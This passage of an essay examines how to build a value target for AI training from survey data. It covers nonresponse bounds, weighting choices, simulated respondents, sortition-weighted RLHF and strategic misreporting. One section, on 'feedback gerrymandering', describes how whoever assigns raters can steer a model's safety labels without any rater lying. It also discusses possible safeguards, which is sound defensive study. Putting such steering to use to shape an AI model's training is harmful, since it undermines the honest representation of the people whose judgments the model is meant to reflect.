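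Parents can reasonably speak for a three-year-old, who has interests but no view on immigration. They are a poor substitute for a fifteen-year-old, particularly on subjects such as religion and sexuality, where teenagers may disagree with their parents and have the most to lose from being overruled. Pollsters can ask teenagers directly, and some surveys already include people from age 16. Lowering that age further, with suitable questions and safeguards, would add children's own opinions to the target.

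### Unknown values and revisable targets

Long-range forecasts of moral opinion are unlikely to succeed. In Gallup's polls, Americans' approval of interracial marriage rose from 4 percent in 1958 to 94 percent in 2021. A proxy in 1958 who assumed that later Americans would share their contemporaries' views would have been wrong by 90 percentage points. Assuming steady liberalization would have worked better for interracial marriage, but not for the death penalty, which 42 percent of Americans supported in 1966 and 80 percent in 1994.

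If a cautious designer assumes that future people will hold the same opinions as the living, $P_F$ equals $P_L$ and the weight given to future people doesn't change the target. If future people get 10 percent of the weight, spreading it evenly over the possible answers moves a 60 to 40 split only to 59 to 41. Giving future people a share therefore matters only to the extent that somebody claims to know how opinion will change.

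The model may also influence the opinions that the proxies are meant to predict. If people grow up asking it for advice, their views may drift toward the ones it expresses, and a later survey would seem to confirm the forecast. Tännsjö describes a similar problem with population policy. If future people owe their existence to a policy and have lives worth living, their representatives will report that they are content with it, whichever policy the living choose. Later agreement with a target is therefore weak evidence that the target was right.

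Another objection is that the living already care about their descendants, so a target built from their answers includes that concern. In the Pew survey described at the start, 88 percent of Americans called spending more on education for future generations a top or important priority. Law and Syropoulos (2026) report that Americans care about future generations more than other people assume, but rarely say so in conversation, the media or politics. A survey can pick up this unspoken concern, but a model that learned about public opinion mainly from published text may underestimate it. *When money is not enough* (Testori, 2026) reports two experiments, with more than 2,000 people in total, in which knowing that a later generation would be affected made people more likely to use a shared resource sustainably.

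Gabriel replies that this kind of concern probably weakens for more distant generations, and that their claims should rest on their own value instead of on whether the living happen to care. That is a good reason to protect future people's interests but a much weaker reason to guess their opinions, since a proxy alive today knows no more about the year 2300 than survey respondents do.

A developer can solve part of the problem by repeating the survey every few years and retraining the model on the results, which replaces guesses about each new generation with that generation's own answers. People born in 2040 would gain more from a target they can change when they grow up than from a 10 percent share of a fixed target that strangers fill in for them. The case for giving them a share now is strongest if the target might become permanent, but that is also when a wrong guess would do the most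 harm, so it is better to keep the target open to revision. Later revision can't undo losses such as an extinct species or a poisoned aquifer. Protecting future people from these losses requires limits on what the model will help with, even where living people would allow more.

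## How to count people who do not vote or do not answer

Repeating a survey every few years adds people from each new generation, but only those who answer. Many people don't vote or don't answer surveys, so a designer has to decide whether to count them and, if so, which opinions to attribute to them.

People are missing from the data for different reasons. Some cannot legally vote, such as noncitizens and, in some US states, people with criminal records. Others could vote but don't. Surveys miss people who refuse to take part and people interviewers never contact. Some respondents also answer "don't know" to particular questions.

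A target built from election results or a list of registered voters excludes people whom the law bars from voting, even though they did not choose to be silent. High turnout does not solve this problem. Lever (2009) notes in *Is Compulsory Voting Justified?* that when Belgium made voting compulsory, women could not vote, and some men had extra votes because of their education or status. Surveys can include people without a vote, as the World Values Survey does with noncitizens.

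### A survey with 40 silent people

Suppose a country has 100 adults, 50 young and 50 old, and a pollster asks all of them whether they support a policy. Twenty of the young people answer, and 14 of them (70 percent) say yes. Forty of the old people answer, and 16 of them (40 percent) say yes. So 30 of the 60 people who answer, or 50 percent, say yes.

Old people make up half the country but two-thirds of respondents. Post-stratification corrects for this by giving each age group half the weight, which puts support at 0.5 × 70 + 0.5 × 40 = 55 percent.

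Without any assumption about the 40 silent people, the survey establishes much less. If all of them oppose the policy, support is 30 percent, and if all of them favor it, support is 70 percent. In general, if a share $r$ of the population answers and a share $p$ of those people say yes, the true share of yes lies in the range

$$rp \;\le\; P(\text{yes}) \;\le\; rp + (1-r)$$

The economist Charles Manski developed worst-case bounds of this kind. The width of the range equals the share of people who don't answer, so a larger survey with the same response rate doesn't narrow it. If 5 percent of people answer, the range is 95 percentage points wide.

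Post-stratification reduces this range to a single figure by assuming that silent people would answer like the people in their own group who did answer. In the example, 70 percent of the 30 silent young people (21) and 40 percent of the 10 silent old people (4) would say yes, which brings the yes total to 55.

The assumption fails when people's reasons for staying silent are related to their opinions. Suppose the policy would fund universities, and students answer surveys more often than young people with jobs. If only half of the silent young people support the policy, the total is 49 instead of 55, and the policy loses its majority. The pollster could fix this by treating students and workers as separate groups, but can't do the same for traits that nobody has measured. For instance, people who distrust institutions may well avoid pollsters, so the assumption is especially risky for questions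 about trust.

A designer can also make the weaker assumption that support among silent people differs by at most 20 points from support among the people in their group who answered. The total then lies between 47 and 63 percent, which is far narrower than 30 to 70 but still doesn't show which side has a majority.

### Whether silence gives up a share

Some people think that anyone who abstains waives their share of the decision, so the target should be 50 percent, the result among those who answered. Saunders (2011), in *The democratic turnout 'problem'*, argues that democracy requires only the opportunity to exercise power, and that the right to vote can be valuable to someone who never uses it. Saunders also argues that letting people choose whether to vote respects their decisions and makes it more likely that decisions are made by the people they affect. Saunders accepts that unequal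 turnout can worsen social disadvantage, but thinks the problem then is the disadvantage, not the failure to vote.

This argument applies to a well-publicized consultation on how an AI model should behave, because people who ignore it have some idea of what they are giving up. It hardly applies to existing survey data. People whom no pollster contacted did not waive anything, and someone who hung up on a pollster in 2018 could not have known that a developer would later train a chatbot on the answers. Pollsters don't treat silence as a waiver either. They post-stratify, which in the example means counting each young person's answer twice as much as an old person's, so that the young people who answered also represent those who didn't.

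The political scientist Arend Lijphart holds that abstention reflects unequal resources and that democracies should correct it. His 1998 paper, *The Problem of Low and Unequal Voter Turnout*, gives Dutch turnout by education before and after compulsory voting ended. In 1967, the last parliamentary election with compulsory voting, turnout ranged only from 93 percent among the least educated to about 97 percent among the most educated. In the first election without the rule, it was about 70 percent in the two least educated groups and 87 percent in the most educated. Lijphart compares this inequality to John Stuart Mill's plan to give educated citizens extra votes, which nearly everyone now rejects as undemocratic. A designer who ignores unequal response rates also gives educated people extra weight, but does not have to defend that choice the way supporters of expert weights do.

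Lijphart's main remedy is compulsory voting. He argues that nonvoters are free riders who enjoy the benefits of democracy without contributing to it, and that requiring people to go to the polls restricts their freedom very little. Lever thinks the moral duty to vote is much less clear than he suggests. In any case, a designer can't fine people for ignoring a survey and can only reweight the answers of those who respond.

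Reweighting would probably not satisfy Lijphart. Even when nonvoters answer a poll, he doubts their answers show what they really want, because nobody has mobilized them politically and many have given the questions little thought. He would prefer to select people at random and have them deliberate together at length. In the example, reweighting gives young people their full half of the target, but it uses the opinions of those who answered to fill the share of those who did not.

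### How nonvoters differ from voters

After the 2024 US presidential election, the Pew Research Center asked nonvoters whom they would have chosen. Donald Trump was named by 44 percent and Kamala Harris by 40 percent, compared with 50 and 48 percent among voters (Hartig, Keeter and colleagues, 2025, *Behind Trump's 2024 Victory, a More Racially and Ethnically Diverse Voter Coalition*). *Trump still would have won in 2024 even if everyone had voted* (OPB, 2025) reports that if everyone eligible had voted, Trump would have won by 48 to 45 percent instead of 49.7 to 48.2.

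Including nonvoters would have changed the distribution of preferences without changing the winner. Among nonvoters, 13 percent preferred some other candidate, compared with 2 percent of voters. With a turnout of 64 percent, including nonvoters would raise the share for other candidates from about 2 to 6 percent. That hardly matters in an election, but a distributional target would give about three times as much weight to people who wanted neither main candidate. Nonvoters were also more likely to lean toward neither party (8 percent, compared with 1 percent of voters), so a sample split evenly between Democrats and Republicans, like the one in the simulated citizen assembly, leaves out a larger share of nonvoters than of voters.

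Nonvoters' preferences can also change quickly. In 2020, they favored Joe Biden over Trump by 46 to 35 percent. A designer who concluded from this that nonvoters lean Democratic would have corrected the 2024 result in the wrong direction. Nonvoters do not lean the same way on every question either. Good Authority's *Trump also captured the support of nonvoters who stayed home* describes a second 2024 survey in which nonvoters favored Trump by 4 points but supported Democratic candidates for Congress at higher rates than voters did.

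Some differences between voters and nonvoters are easy to correct by weighting for age and education. In Pew's data, people under 30 made up 30 percent of nonvoters and 15 percent of voters, and 48 percent of nonvoters had at most a high school education, compared with 28 percent of voters.

But Pew's nonvoters belonged to a panel whose members take two or three surveys a month, so they may not resemble nonvoters who don't answer surveys. An Australian study suggests that this matters. When pollsters asked Australians whether they would still vote if it were voluntary, the answers implied a turnout of 88.8 percent. After allowing for people who don't answer surveys and for those who exaggerate how likely they are to vote, *Non-Compulsory Voting in Australia?* put the likely figure at 55 to 70 percent. It also found that the surveys overstated how much the conservative parties would gain from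 lower turnout.

### What changes when people have to vote

Compulsory voting is another way to find out what nonvoters want, because it brings many of them to the polls. From 1925 to 1948, the Swiss canton of Vaud fined people who did not vote, and police collected the fines at their homes. Bechtel, Hangartner and Schmid (2016), in *Does Compulsory Voting Increase Support for Leftist Policy?*, estimate that the policy raised turnout in federal referendums by almost 30 percentage points and support for left-wing positions by up to 20 points.

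The increase in left-wing support seems too large to come only from opinions that nonvoters already held. If turnout rose from 60 to 90 percent, a third of the voters were new, and left-wing support among them would have to be 60 points higher than among the others to raise overall support by 20 points. Compulsory voting may also have changed campaigns and opinions, or the upper end of the estimate may be too high. Even when turnout in Vaud was nearly universal, it included only men, because Swiss women could not vote in federal referendums until 1971.

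*Electoral and Policy Consequences of Voter Turnout* (Fowler, 2013) found that compulsory voting in Australia raised turnout by 24 points and the Labor Party's share of the vote by 7 to 10 points. *Compulsory voting, turnout, and support for left-wing parties* (Held, 2023) reanalyzed the case with more detailed data and found little evidence that higher turnout directly helped Labor. Labor ran candidates in more districts under compulsory voting, which could explain some of its gains. The Great Depression and changes to the electoral system may also have affected the results.

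Hoffman, León and Lombardi (2017), in *Compulsory Voting, Turnout, and Government Spending*, found that weakly enforced fines for not voting raised turnout in Austria by about 10 percentage points, with no evidence of any effect on election results or government spending. The added voters tended to be nonpartisan, uninterested in politics and poorly informed. Lijphart cites an estimate from 19 democracies that each extra point of turnout adds about a third of a point to the left's share of the vote. By that estimate, the left would have gained about 3 points in Austria.

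Carey and Horiuchi found that incomes in Venezuela became more unequal after the country stopped requiring people to vote. This supports Lijphart's claim that turnout affects whose interests governments serve, though it is a single case.

These studies give a designer no standard correction to apply. People who don't vote or answer sometimes differ from those who do, even after weighting, but the size and direction of the difference depend on the country, the year and the question. The studies also measure what happens when nonvoters start voting, which can change what parties offer and what people think. Including nonvoters in a survey doesn't have those effects.

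### "Don't know" as an answer

A designer could treat silence as an answer and train the model to reproduce it, instead of ignoring silent people or guessing their opinions. The target in the worked example would then be 30 percent yes, 30 percent no and 40 percent no answer.

Keeping "don't know" answers as a separate share of the target makes good sense, because the people who gave them were asked and replied. It also avoids inventing opinions for people who have none. Suppose 40 percent of a population supports a policy, 20 percent opposes it and 40 percent doesn't know. If the designer drops the "don't know" answers and rescales the rest, support in the target rises to 67 percent. A model trained on that target would express support two-thirds of the time, although most people do not support the policy.

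Counting people as having no opinion makes much less sense when they never received the survey, because a more persistent pollster could then change the training target without anyone changing their mind. A refusal is also hard to interpret, since it may come from fear, protest or a lack of time. Even "don't know" can mean that someone is torn, has never thought about the matter or would rather not say. Survey teams should therefore record these reasons separately where they can.

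A chatbot that draws "no answer" can say that it is undecided, but a system that has to act will fall back on whatever default its developer chose. Lever describes a similar problem with letting voters choose "none of the above". If that option wins and the country holds a new election, the current government stays in office longer.

### How AI datasets treat silence

AI researchers often remove non-answers from their data. *Specializing Large Language Models to Simulate Survey Response Distributions for Global Populations* left "not applicable" and "refuse to answer" out of its World Values Survey data because people rarely gave those answers. This is reasonable when such answers are rare, because dropping 2 percent of the answers and rescaling the rest raises each remaining answer's share by at most 2 percentage points. The effect could be much larger on a sensitive question that many people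 refuse to answer.

Researchers often treat a model's refusals to answer the same way. Jian and colleagues took a model's first-token probabilities, kept only those for valid answer letters, and rescaled them. With this method, a model that would decline to answer nine times out of ten can still get a high score if the remaining tenth of its probability is spread correctly over the answers, so the score is a poor guide to what users would see.

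The paid raters who compare answers for AI training have all chosen to do the work, even when the panel fills quotas by age and sex. A pollster who draws a random sample knows how many people didn't respond and can calculate worst-case bounds. A developer that recruits through a job platform usually has no list of the people who might have taken part, so it can't calculate a response rate or say how wide the bounds should be.

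### Simulated answers for missing people

A language model can supply an answer for anyone whose age, sex and country are known, and these answers can look good when each question is checked separately. In *Beyond Marginal Distributions*, Williams, Weeber and colleagues (2026) tested whether the answers also fit together across questions.

The team simulated ten groups, such as Germans, women and conservatives, on 193 questions from the World Values Survey. They told a small model, Microsoft's Phi-3, which group to answer as, and compared the results with those from OpinionGPT, a set of versions of Phi-3 trained on posts from Reddit forums where members of a particular group answer questions. On single questions, OpinionGPT came closer to the real answers for eight of the ten groups. When told which group to imitate, Phi-3 often gave one stereotyped answer nearly every time, while OpinionGPT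 often exaggerated the disagreement within a group.

The team then measured how closely the groups' average answers to each pair of questions rose and fell together. For example, groups that put more weight on family might also show more respect for authority. The correlation between the simulated and real patterns was 0.09 for OpinionGPT and 0.16 for the instructed model, where 1 is a perfect match. The patterns from two random halves of the real respondents correlated at 0.999. When the team combined the questions into 12 broad topics, OpinionGPT's correlation fell to about zero and the instructed model's rose only to 0.24.

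These results come from one small model working in English, and larger models may do better. The comparison also uses group averages, so it doesn't directly test whether the simulated individuals have coherent views. But it revealed a failure that single-question scores can't detect. Suppose half of a population wants both higher taxes and more public spending, and the other half wants neither. A model that matches each question separately and draws its answers independently will answer yes to more spending and no to higher taxes a quarter of the time, although nobody in the population holds that combination of views. This matters if the model has to draw up a budget, though not if it only ever answers one question.

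Even on single questions, training can improve a model's scores without teaching it much about a particular group. Cao and colleagues trained a version of Llama 3 on survey results and tested it on countries and questions it had not seen together in training. Its average similarity to the real answers rose from 0.61 to 0.82, on a scale from 0 to 1. When they replaced the country in each question with a random one, the trained model still scored 0.79, so most of the improvement came from learning what survey answers generally look like. The models' answers also varied less from country to country than real people's answers do.

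A more basic limit on simulation is that a model learns from people who answered surveys or posted online. When it simulates a silent young worker, it relies on the assumption that he or she thinks like similar people who have spoken. Post-stratification relies on the same assumption, but for broader groups. If distrust keeps some people away from both pollsters and Reddit, the model has no good way to learn how their opinions differ. Simulation is more useful when people have answered most of a survey and skipped a few questions, because their other answers offer some evidence.

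### Going back to people who did not answer

Evidence about people who do not vote or answer has to come from some of those people. *Proportional Non-Voter Sortition* (2024) proposes filling some parliamentary seats by lot from citizens who did not vote. In the simplest version, if 36 percent of citizens abstain, nonvoters get 36 percent of the seats. Supporters expect parties to pay more attention to nonvoters as a result, and the new members to voice opinions that parliament would otherwise not hear. Anyone selected may decline, and the draw continues until someone accepts, so only nonvoters willing to serve would become members.

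Survey researchers similarly draw a random sample of the people who did not respond, try much harder to reach them, and let their answers represent everyone who did not respond at first. Suppose 600 of 1,000 people answer a survey, and the pollster follows up with 100 of the other 400, visiting them at home and paying them for their time. If 70 of the 100 answer, nothing is known about the remaining 30 percent of the initial nonrespondents, who make up 12 percent of the population. Apart from ordinary sampling error, the worst-case range shrinks from 40 points to 12. The designer still has to assume something about that 12 percent, but misjudging their support by 20 points would move the target by only 2.4 points.

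## How much the choice of people and weights changes the target

A group's effect on the target is its weight multiplied by the difference between its answers and everyone else's. Changing the weights therefore can't move the target by more than the largest difference between groups' answers.

### An upper bound

Suppose a designer replaces the weights $w$ with new weights $w'$ and leaves each group's answers as they were. Let $\delta$ be the total variation distance between the two sets of weights. Both sets sum to one, so the groups that lose weight lose $\delta$ in total, and the groups that gain weight gain $\delta$ in total. Let $L$ be the average distribution of answers among the groups that lose weight, with each group counted in proportion to its loss, and let $G$ be the same average for the groups that gain. The target then changes from $P$ to $P'$ by

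$$P' - P = \sum_g (w'_g - w_g)\,P_g = \delta\,(G - L)$$

The target therefore moves by exactly $\delta$ times the distance between $G$ and $L$. Two averages can't be further apart than the two most distant groups, so

$$\mathrm{TV}(P, P') \;\le\; \mathrm{TV}(w, w') \times \max_{g,h}\, \mathrm{TV}(P_g, P_h)$$

In the earlier three-country example, switching from weighting people equally to weighting countries equally changes the weights by 0.47, and the two most distant countries are 0.7 apart. The target can therefore change by at most 0.33, and it actually changes by 0.29.

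If all the groups are within 10 points of one another on a question, no choice of weights can move the target on that question by more than 10 points. Changing a group's weight from 2 to 5 percent moves the target by at most 3 points, however unusual the group's opinions are.

The same reasoning applies to deciding whose values count. Removing a group with a share $s$ of the weight, and scaling up the others, moves the target by $s$ times the distance between that group and everyone else. Dropping a minority with 2 percent of the weight therefore moves the target by only 2 percent of that distance. The small shift doesn't justify leaving the group out, because the group loses all its influence.

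### Moral opinion in 25 countries

Real surveys show how much change the bound allows in practice. *In 25-Country Survey, Americans Especially Likely To View Fellow Citizens as Morally Bad* (Evans, Lesage and colleagues, 2026) reports a Pew Research Center survey in which more than 30,000 adults said whether various behaviors are morally unacceptable, morally acceptable or not a moral issue. The table averages the "unacceptable" answers first with equal weight for each country, then with each country weighted by its total population. The last column gives the largest change the bound allows.

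| Behavior | Lowest and highest country | Equal countries | Equal persons | Change | Bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Married people having an affair | 53%, 92% | 74.8% | 78.2% | 3.4 | 20 |
| Homosexuality | 5%, 96% | 35.1% | 51.5% | 16.4 | 46 |
| Drinking alcohol | 7%, 83% | 30.1% | 52.3% | 22.2 | 38 |

Weighting countries by population gives very different weights from counting them equally, with a total variation distance of about 0.5 between the two. India alone has 41 percent of the people in these countries but gets only 4 percent of the weight when countries count equally. The choice hardly changes the target for views on extramarital affairs, which most people in every country condemn, but it moves the target for views on homosexuality by 16 points.

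The target changes even more on alcohol than on homosexuality, although countries differ less about alcohol. Only India, the United States, Indonesia, Nigeria and Brazil gain weight in the switch to counting each person equally. On average, weighted by each country's gain, 67 percent of their people call drinking unacceptable, compared with 23 percent in the countries that lose weight. For homosexuality, the averages are 60 and 27 percent. A wide range of opinion across countries therefore makes a large change possible, but the size of the change depends on whether the countries that gain weight disagree with those that lose it.

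These figures also show an advantage of a distributional target over a point target. If the designer weights countries by adult population instead of total population, the person-weighted share for homosexuality falls from 51.5 to about 50 percent. Many designers would hardly notice this choice, but it could flip a point target that follows the majority, while the distributional target moves by about 2 points.

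Which countries a survey covers can matter more than how a designer weights them. Pew didn't ask these questions in China, which would make up about 29 percent of the combined population if added to the other 25 countries. Depending on what Chinese people think, the person-weighted share who call homosexuality unacceptable could then be anywhere from 37 to 65 percent. With equal country weights, the average could only be between 34 and 38 percent.

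Groups within a country usually differ less than countries do. In many of the countries where men and women differ on homosexuality, men are about 10 points more likely to call it unacceptable. The gap is unusually large in Greece, where 40 percent of men and 20 percent of women call it unacceptable, but even there a sample with 60 percent men instead of 50 would be off by only 2 points. Education can matter more. In Mexico, 70 percent of adults without a secondary education think using marijuana is wrong, compared with 39 percent of those with one. If the more educated group's share of the sample were 20 percentage points too high, the sample would understate disapproval by about 6 points.

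People in the same demographic group can hold very different opinions in different places. Evans and colleagues found that 93 percent of Muslims in Indonesia call abortion morally wrong, compared with a third of Muslims in Israel. Giving Muslims more weight could therefore move the target in opposite directions, depending on where the surveyed Muslims live.

### Reweighting simulated groups

The evidence from AI experiments is less direct. In *Demographic Pluralism*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) estimated each country's opinions without survey answers. They divided the population into groups by age and gender, and also by education, religion or ethnicity where a language model classified these as relevant to the question. The model then wrote several perspectives for each group, such as Belgian Christian men with university degrees. A language model predicted how a person with each perspective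 would answer, and they averaged the predictions within each group, then across groups.

For the second average, they tried three sets of weights. Population weights followed the groups' estimated shares of the population, equal weights counted every group the same, and inverse weights gave small groups slightly more weight than large ones. They compared the results with survey answers for 28,763 country-question pairs from GlobalOpinionQA. With Mistral-7B as the predictor, the average Jensen-Shannon distance from the survey answers was 0.2884 for population weights, 0.2869 for equal weights and 0.2870 for inverse weights. With each of the other three models, the distances for the best and worst weights differed by at most 0.008.

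This is weak evidence that weights don't matter, partly because two of the three sets are nearly the same. For $n$ groups, the inverse weight of a group with population share $w_i$ is

$$\frac{1 - w_i}{n - 1}$$

which is only $1/(n-1)$ times as far from equal weights as the population weights are. The median question had 16 groups. With that many, a group with 20 percent of the population gets 5.3 percent of the inverse weight and a group with 1 percent gets 6.6 percent, while equal weights give both 6.25 percent. The experiment therefore really compares two sets of weights, not three.

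The groups were also simulated by a language model. If the model makes their answers too similar, the bound guarantees that reweighting the groups will have little effect, however much the real groups differ. Fit to a survey also measures only indirectly how far the target moved, because two estimates can be equally far from the survey in opposite directions.

Equal weights did slightly better than population weights. This would be odd if the group estimates were accurate, because the surveys aim to represent whole populations. But Wu and colleagues found that the predictions tended to be worse for larger groups, so population weights gave more influence to the larger errors. They caution that equal weighting isn't a universal rule of fairness.

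The number of perspectives given to each group mattered much more in their tests than the weights between groups. On the questions for which they could obtain individual survey records, giving each group one perspective instead of several raised the distance from 0.21 to 0.31. For estimating opinion by simulation, capturing disagreement within groups seems worth more effort than adjusting the weights between them.

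### Training on a representative panel

In *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF*, Sana, Wu and Wells (2026) trained models on ratings from real people. The ratings came from PRISM, a public dataset in which people from several countries scored competing AI replies and gave details about themselves. The volunteers didn't match any particular population, so the team corrected for this in two ways.

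One correction was to draw a panel of 145 of the 1,394 raters by lot, as organizers do for a citizens' assembly. The panel had to match the US adult population, within a tolerance, on ethnicity, religion, marital status, education, employment, gender and age. The lottery also maximized the smallest chance of selection, so that people from scarce groups had a real chance of taking part. The other correction kept all 1,394 raters and weighted each by their chance of being picked in that lottery.

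The team trained four versions of Llama-3.1-8B, one each on data from the panel, the reweighted raters, the unweighted raters and a subset that PRISM's creators had chosen to represent Americans. They tested these models and the original on 3,000 questions based on the principles from Anthropic's consultation of about 1,000 American adults. GPT-5.2 ranked the five answers to each question five times. In the table, a model gets 4 points for ranking first and 0 for ranking last.

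| Training data | Raters | Comparisons | Average points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Panel drawn by lot | 145 | 5,737 | 2.46 |
| PRISM's US subset | 230 | 9,541 | 2.12 |
| All raters, reweighted | 1,394 | 57,750 | 2.01 |
| All raters, unweighted | 1,394 | 57,750 | 1.93 |
| None (original model) | 0 | 0 | 1.49 |

The order was the same for two smaller Llama models. The judge preferred the panel model to the unweighted one 61.8 percent of the time, and to the model trained on the US subset 57.6 percent.

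The reweighted and unweighted models learned from the same people and comparisons, so the best test of the weights themselves is to match these two models against each other. The reweighted model won 52.0 percent of the time. That small gain may not come entirely from demographics, because the reweighting also stopped people who had made many comparisons from counting more than people who had made few.

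The panel's larger lead is harder to explain. Sana and colleagues prove that panel training minimizes the same quantity as reweighted training, when averaged over all the panels the lottery could draw. Demographic balance alone therefore does little to explain why the panel model did so much better than the reweighted one. The team drew only one panel, so the lead could come from which 145 people happened to be on it. The panel model also went through its much smaller dataset about 20 times, compared with twice for the models trained on all raters, but it still came first after the team shortened its training.

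The panel was meant to represent Americans, but only 56 of its 145 members were in the United States, and 27 were in the United Kingdom. The quotas gave it the right share of groups such as married people and college graduates, but a married British graduate could fill an American's place. This is a serious gap, because moral opinion differs so much between countries.

The test may also understate how much weights matter. Anthropic's organizers had dropped statements that divided the opinion groups, so the questions leave out many of the subjects where changing the weights would have the most effect.

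### Training on one group at a time

An earlier experiment gave all the weight to one group, then all of it to another. For *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs in Safety* (2025), Ali, Zhao and colleagues had 1,095 people in the United States and Germany rate AI responses to prompts about gender on a five-point scale for qualities such as toxicity and emotional awareness. The researchers then trained seven models on equal numbers of ratings from contrasting groups and had GPT-4o-mini score the models' answers.

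Training on liberals' ratings instead of conservatives' raised models' emotional awareness by 0.049, or about 5 percentage points. Using white raters instead of Black raters raised it by 0.046, and using women instead of men lowered toxicity by 0.035. These differences were statistically significant, but they are small given that each comparison replaces one group entirely with another, which changes the weights by 1, the largest possible distance. Going from 50 to 60 percent women changes the weights by 0.1, so if the effect scales in proportion, toxicity would change by less than 0.004.

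This is likely because people within each group disagreed a lot. Agreement on toxicity among raters of the same group was only 0.33 to 0.44, where 1 is perfect. When two groups' opinions overlap this much, their averages can't be very far apart.

How the researchers handled disagreement between raters mattered more than whose ratings they used. Compared with no training, keeping every individual rating reduced toxicity by 0.242, while replacing the ratings of each response with a majority vote reduced it by only 0.158. Keeping only the responses on which all raters agreed reduced it by 0.039. Averaging the ratings of each response worked almost as well as keeping them all (0.229), so the extra training examples that come from keeping every rating probably aren't the main reason it did better.

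Ali and colleagues studied only two countries and one topic. Differences between groups would probably be larger for opinions on religion or punishment than for the tone of a reply, and larger between Sweden and Nigeria than between American liberals and conservatives.

### When the total is right and the groups are wrong

So far the weights have applied to known group opinions, but declaring weights doesn't guarantee that a model has learned those opinions. In Wu and Bodhwani's example from the start, two equally weighted groups choose option A with probabilities 0.8 and 0.2. A model that swaps the two groups' probabilities still matches the overall probability of 0.5 exactly.

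The error becomes visible if the weights change. Suppose a developer weights the model's predictions for the two groups equally, then later gives the first group 70 percent of the weight. Support for A in the target should rise from 50 to 62 percent. Because the model has the groups reversed, support in its output instead falls to 38 percent, further from the first group's opinion.

Wu and Bodhwani present this as a mathematical possibility, not something they observed. Evidence from *Demographic Pluralism* suggests that complete reversals are not typical. The paper matched 79 percent of its simulated groups to survey respondents with the same characteristics. Estimates that fit a country's overall opinion well also tended to fit its groups well, with a correlation of 0.80. Errors were still larger for groups, averaging 0.27 compared with 0.21 for whole countries. A developer who plans to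 adjust the weights after training should therefore check the model against each group, because a good overall score is weak evidence of what an adjustment will do.

### Who judges what

The training data can also follow different weights from the stated ones, even when the stated weights are correct. People rating AI responses don't have time to judge them all, so someone has to assign each rater a few. Liu, Guo and Conitzer (2026), in *Feedback Gerrymandering*, show that whoever makes these assignments can steer the model even if every rater answers honestly and does the same amount of work as before.

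Suppose one rater is strict about health advice and relaxed about politics, and another is the reverse. If the first judges a political response and the second a health response, both responses will probably pass, but if the raters swap, both will probably fail. The results depend on who judges which response, even though each rater judges one response honestly in both cases.

The researchers tested this on existing datasets in which many people had judged the same conversations with an AI. In one design, they assigned 3 of 104 responses to each of 104 people, so that each response had 3 judges, with a fixed number of men and women. A program used people's past judgments to predict who would call which response unsafe, then chose the assignment predicted to produce the most "unsafe" judgments. They trained a small language model on the real judgments of the people assigned. For comparison,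 they also trained models on six random assignments with the same headcounts.

| Design | People | Responses judged by each | Change in unsafe flags (percentage points) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First dataset, split 1 | 104 | 3 | +63.1 | 48.5 to 76.7 |
| First dataset, split 2 | 104 | 3 | +5.0 | 0.1 to 12.7 |
| Second dataset, smaller | 144 | 3 on average | +8.9 | 5.0 to 13.1 |
| Second dataset, larger | 144 | 9 on average | +6.1 | −2.6 to 14.1 |

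The target formula shows why fixed headcounts give so little protection. Each of the 104 people has the same weight over the whole dataset, but on any single response, three people have a weight of one third each and the other 101 have none. That is a total variation distance of 0.97 from equal weights, so the bound allows almost any result for that response. The deviations for different responses tend to cancel out when people are assigned at random, but a manipulator can assign them so that the deviations all point the same way.

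This works only because people's strictness varies with the subject. Someone who is strict about everything adds the same number of "unsafe" judgments wherever they are assigned.

The size of the effect is very uncertain. The interval for the larger design includes zero, and when Liu and colleagues compared it with two other random assignments, the estimate was −5.5 points. Models trained on different random assignments in that design disagreed on 13 percent of decisions on average. Chance alone can therefore change a model noticeably when only three people judge each response.

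The 63-point result is an outlier, and it measures the change in the share of responses flagged, not the change in the model's scores. A response is flagged when its score crosses a threshold, so a modest shift in scores can change the result for many responses near the threshold. In a separate test, 48 people rated how hazardous driving videos looked. Steering the assignments upward raised the trained model's scores by only 3.6 points out of 100, but raised the share of videos it flagged as hazardous by 12.5 percentage points.

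The most promising safeguard was to limit the assigner's freedom. On the driving videos, models steered upward and downward ended up 7.0 points apart. When a public rule that ignored past judgments determined half of the assignments, the gap fell to 2.8 points, with no loss of data. A quota requiring each person to judge a set number of videos from each group of similar ones also narrowed the gap, but the same kind of quota had no clear benefit for the AI conversations. The public rule is also easier for outsiders to check than the quota, because they can run it themselves and compare the result with who judged what.

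## Whether organized groups can move the target by misreporting

An organizer can steer a model by choosing who judges what, even if every rater is honest. Respondents can also steer it by giving answers they don't believe. Whether that works depends mostly on how the developer uses the answers.

### Drawing answers in proportion to support

A model that gives each answer in proportion to its support works like random dictatorship, which *Manipulation of Schemes that Mix Voting with Chance* (Gibbard, 1977) describes as drawing one ballot from a hat.

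Nobody can gain by lying about their first choice under this rule. A ballot has no effect unless it is drawn, and then the option it names wins. If one of 1,000 people prefers answer A but names B, that person ends up worse off, because the model gives A 0.1 percentage points less often and B 0.1 points more often, whatever the other 999 people said.

Very few other rules have this property. Gibbard proved that every strategyproof rule based on rankings is a mixture of rules that only one voter can influence and rules that limit the outcome to a fixed pair of options. One example is drawing two options at random and holding a majority vote between them. If there are at least three options and the rule must never pick one that everybody ranks below some other option, only mixtures of dictatorships are left.

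Gibbard thought this was bad news, because a community that draws one ballot ignores all the others. His objection is weaker for a chatbot, which may answer the same question thousands of times and so give every view its share of the answers, but it remains strong for a system that makes a single important decision.

The guarantee also assumes that people want the model to give their favorite answer as often as possible. Someone might support a policy but think the model should endorse it only 60 percent of the time. If 80 percent of the other respondents say yes, this person brings the model closer to 60 percent by saying no.

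Ties cause a further problem. Suppose one person likes A and B equally and everyone else likes only B. If the first person names A, the others lose and nobody gains. *The Impossibility of Extending Random Dictatorship to Weak Preferences* (2015) proves that once people may report ties, no extension of random dictatorship can both avoid such waste and remain strategyproof.

### Why a coalition can still gain

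Suppose 40 percent of people like answer X best, 35 percent like Y best and 25 percent like Z best. Supporters of X and Y value a compromise answer, C, at 0.9, on a scale where their favorite is worth 1 and the remaining answers are worth 0.

If everyone is honest, X's supporters get an average value of 0.40 and Y's supporters get 0.35. If both groups agree to name C, the model gives C 75 percent of the time, and both groups' average value rises to 0.675. Z's supporters still get Z 25 percent of the time.

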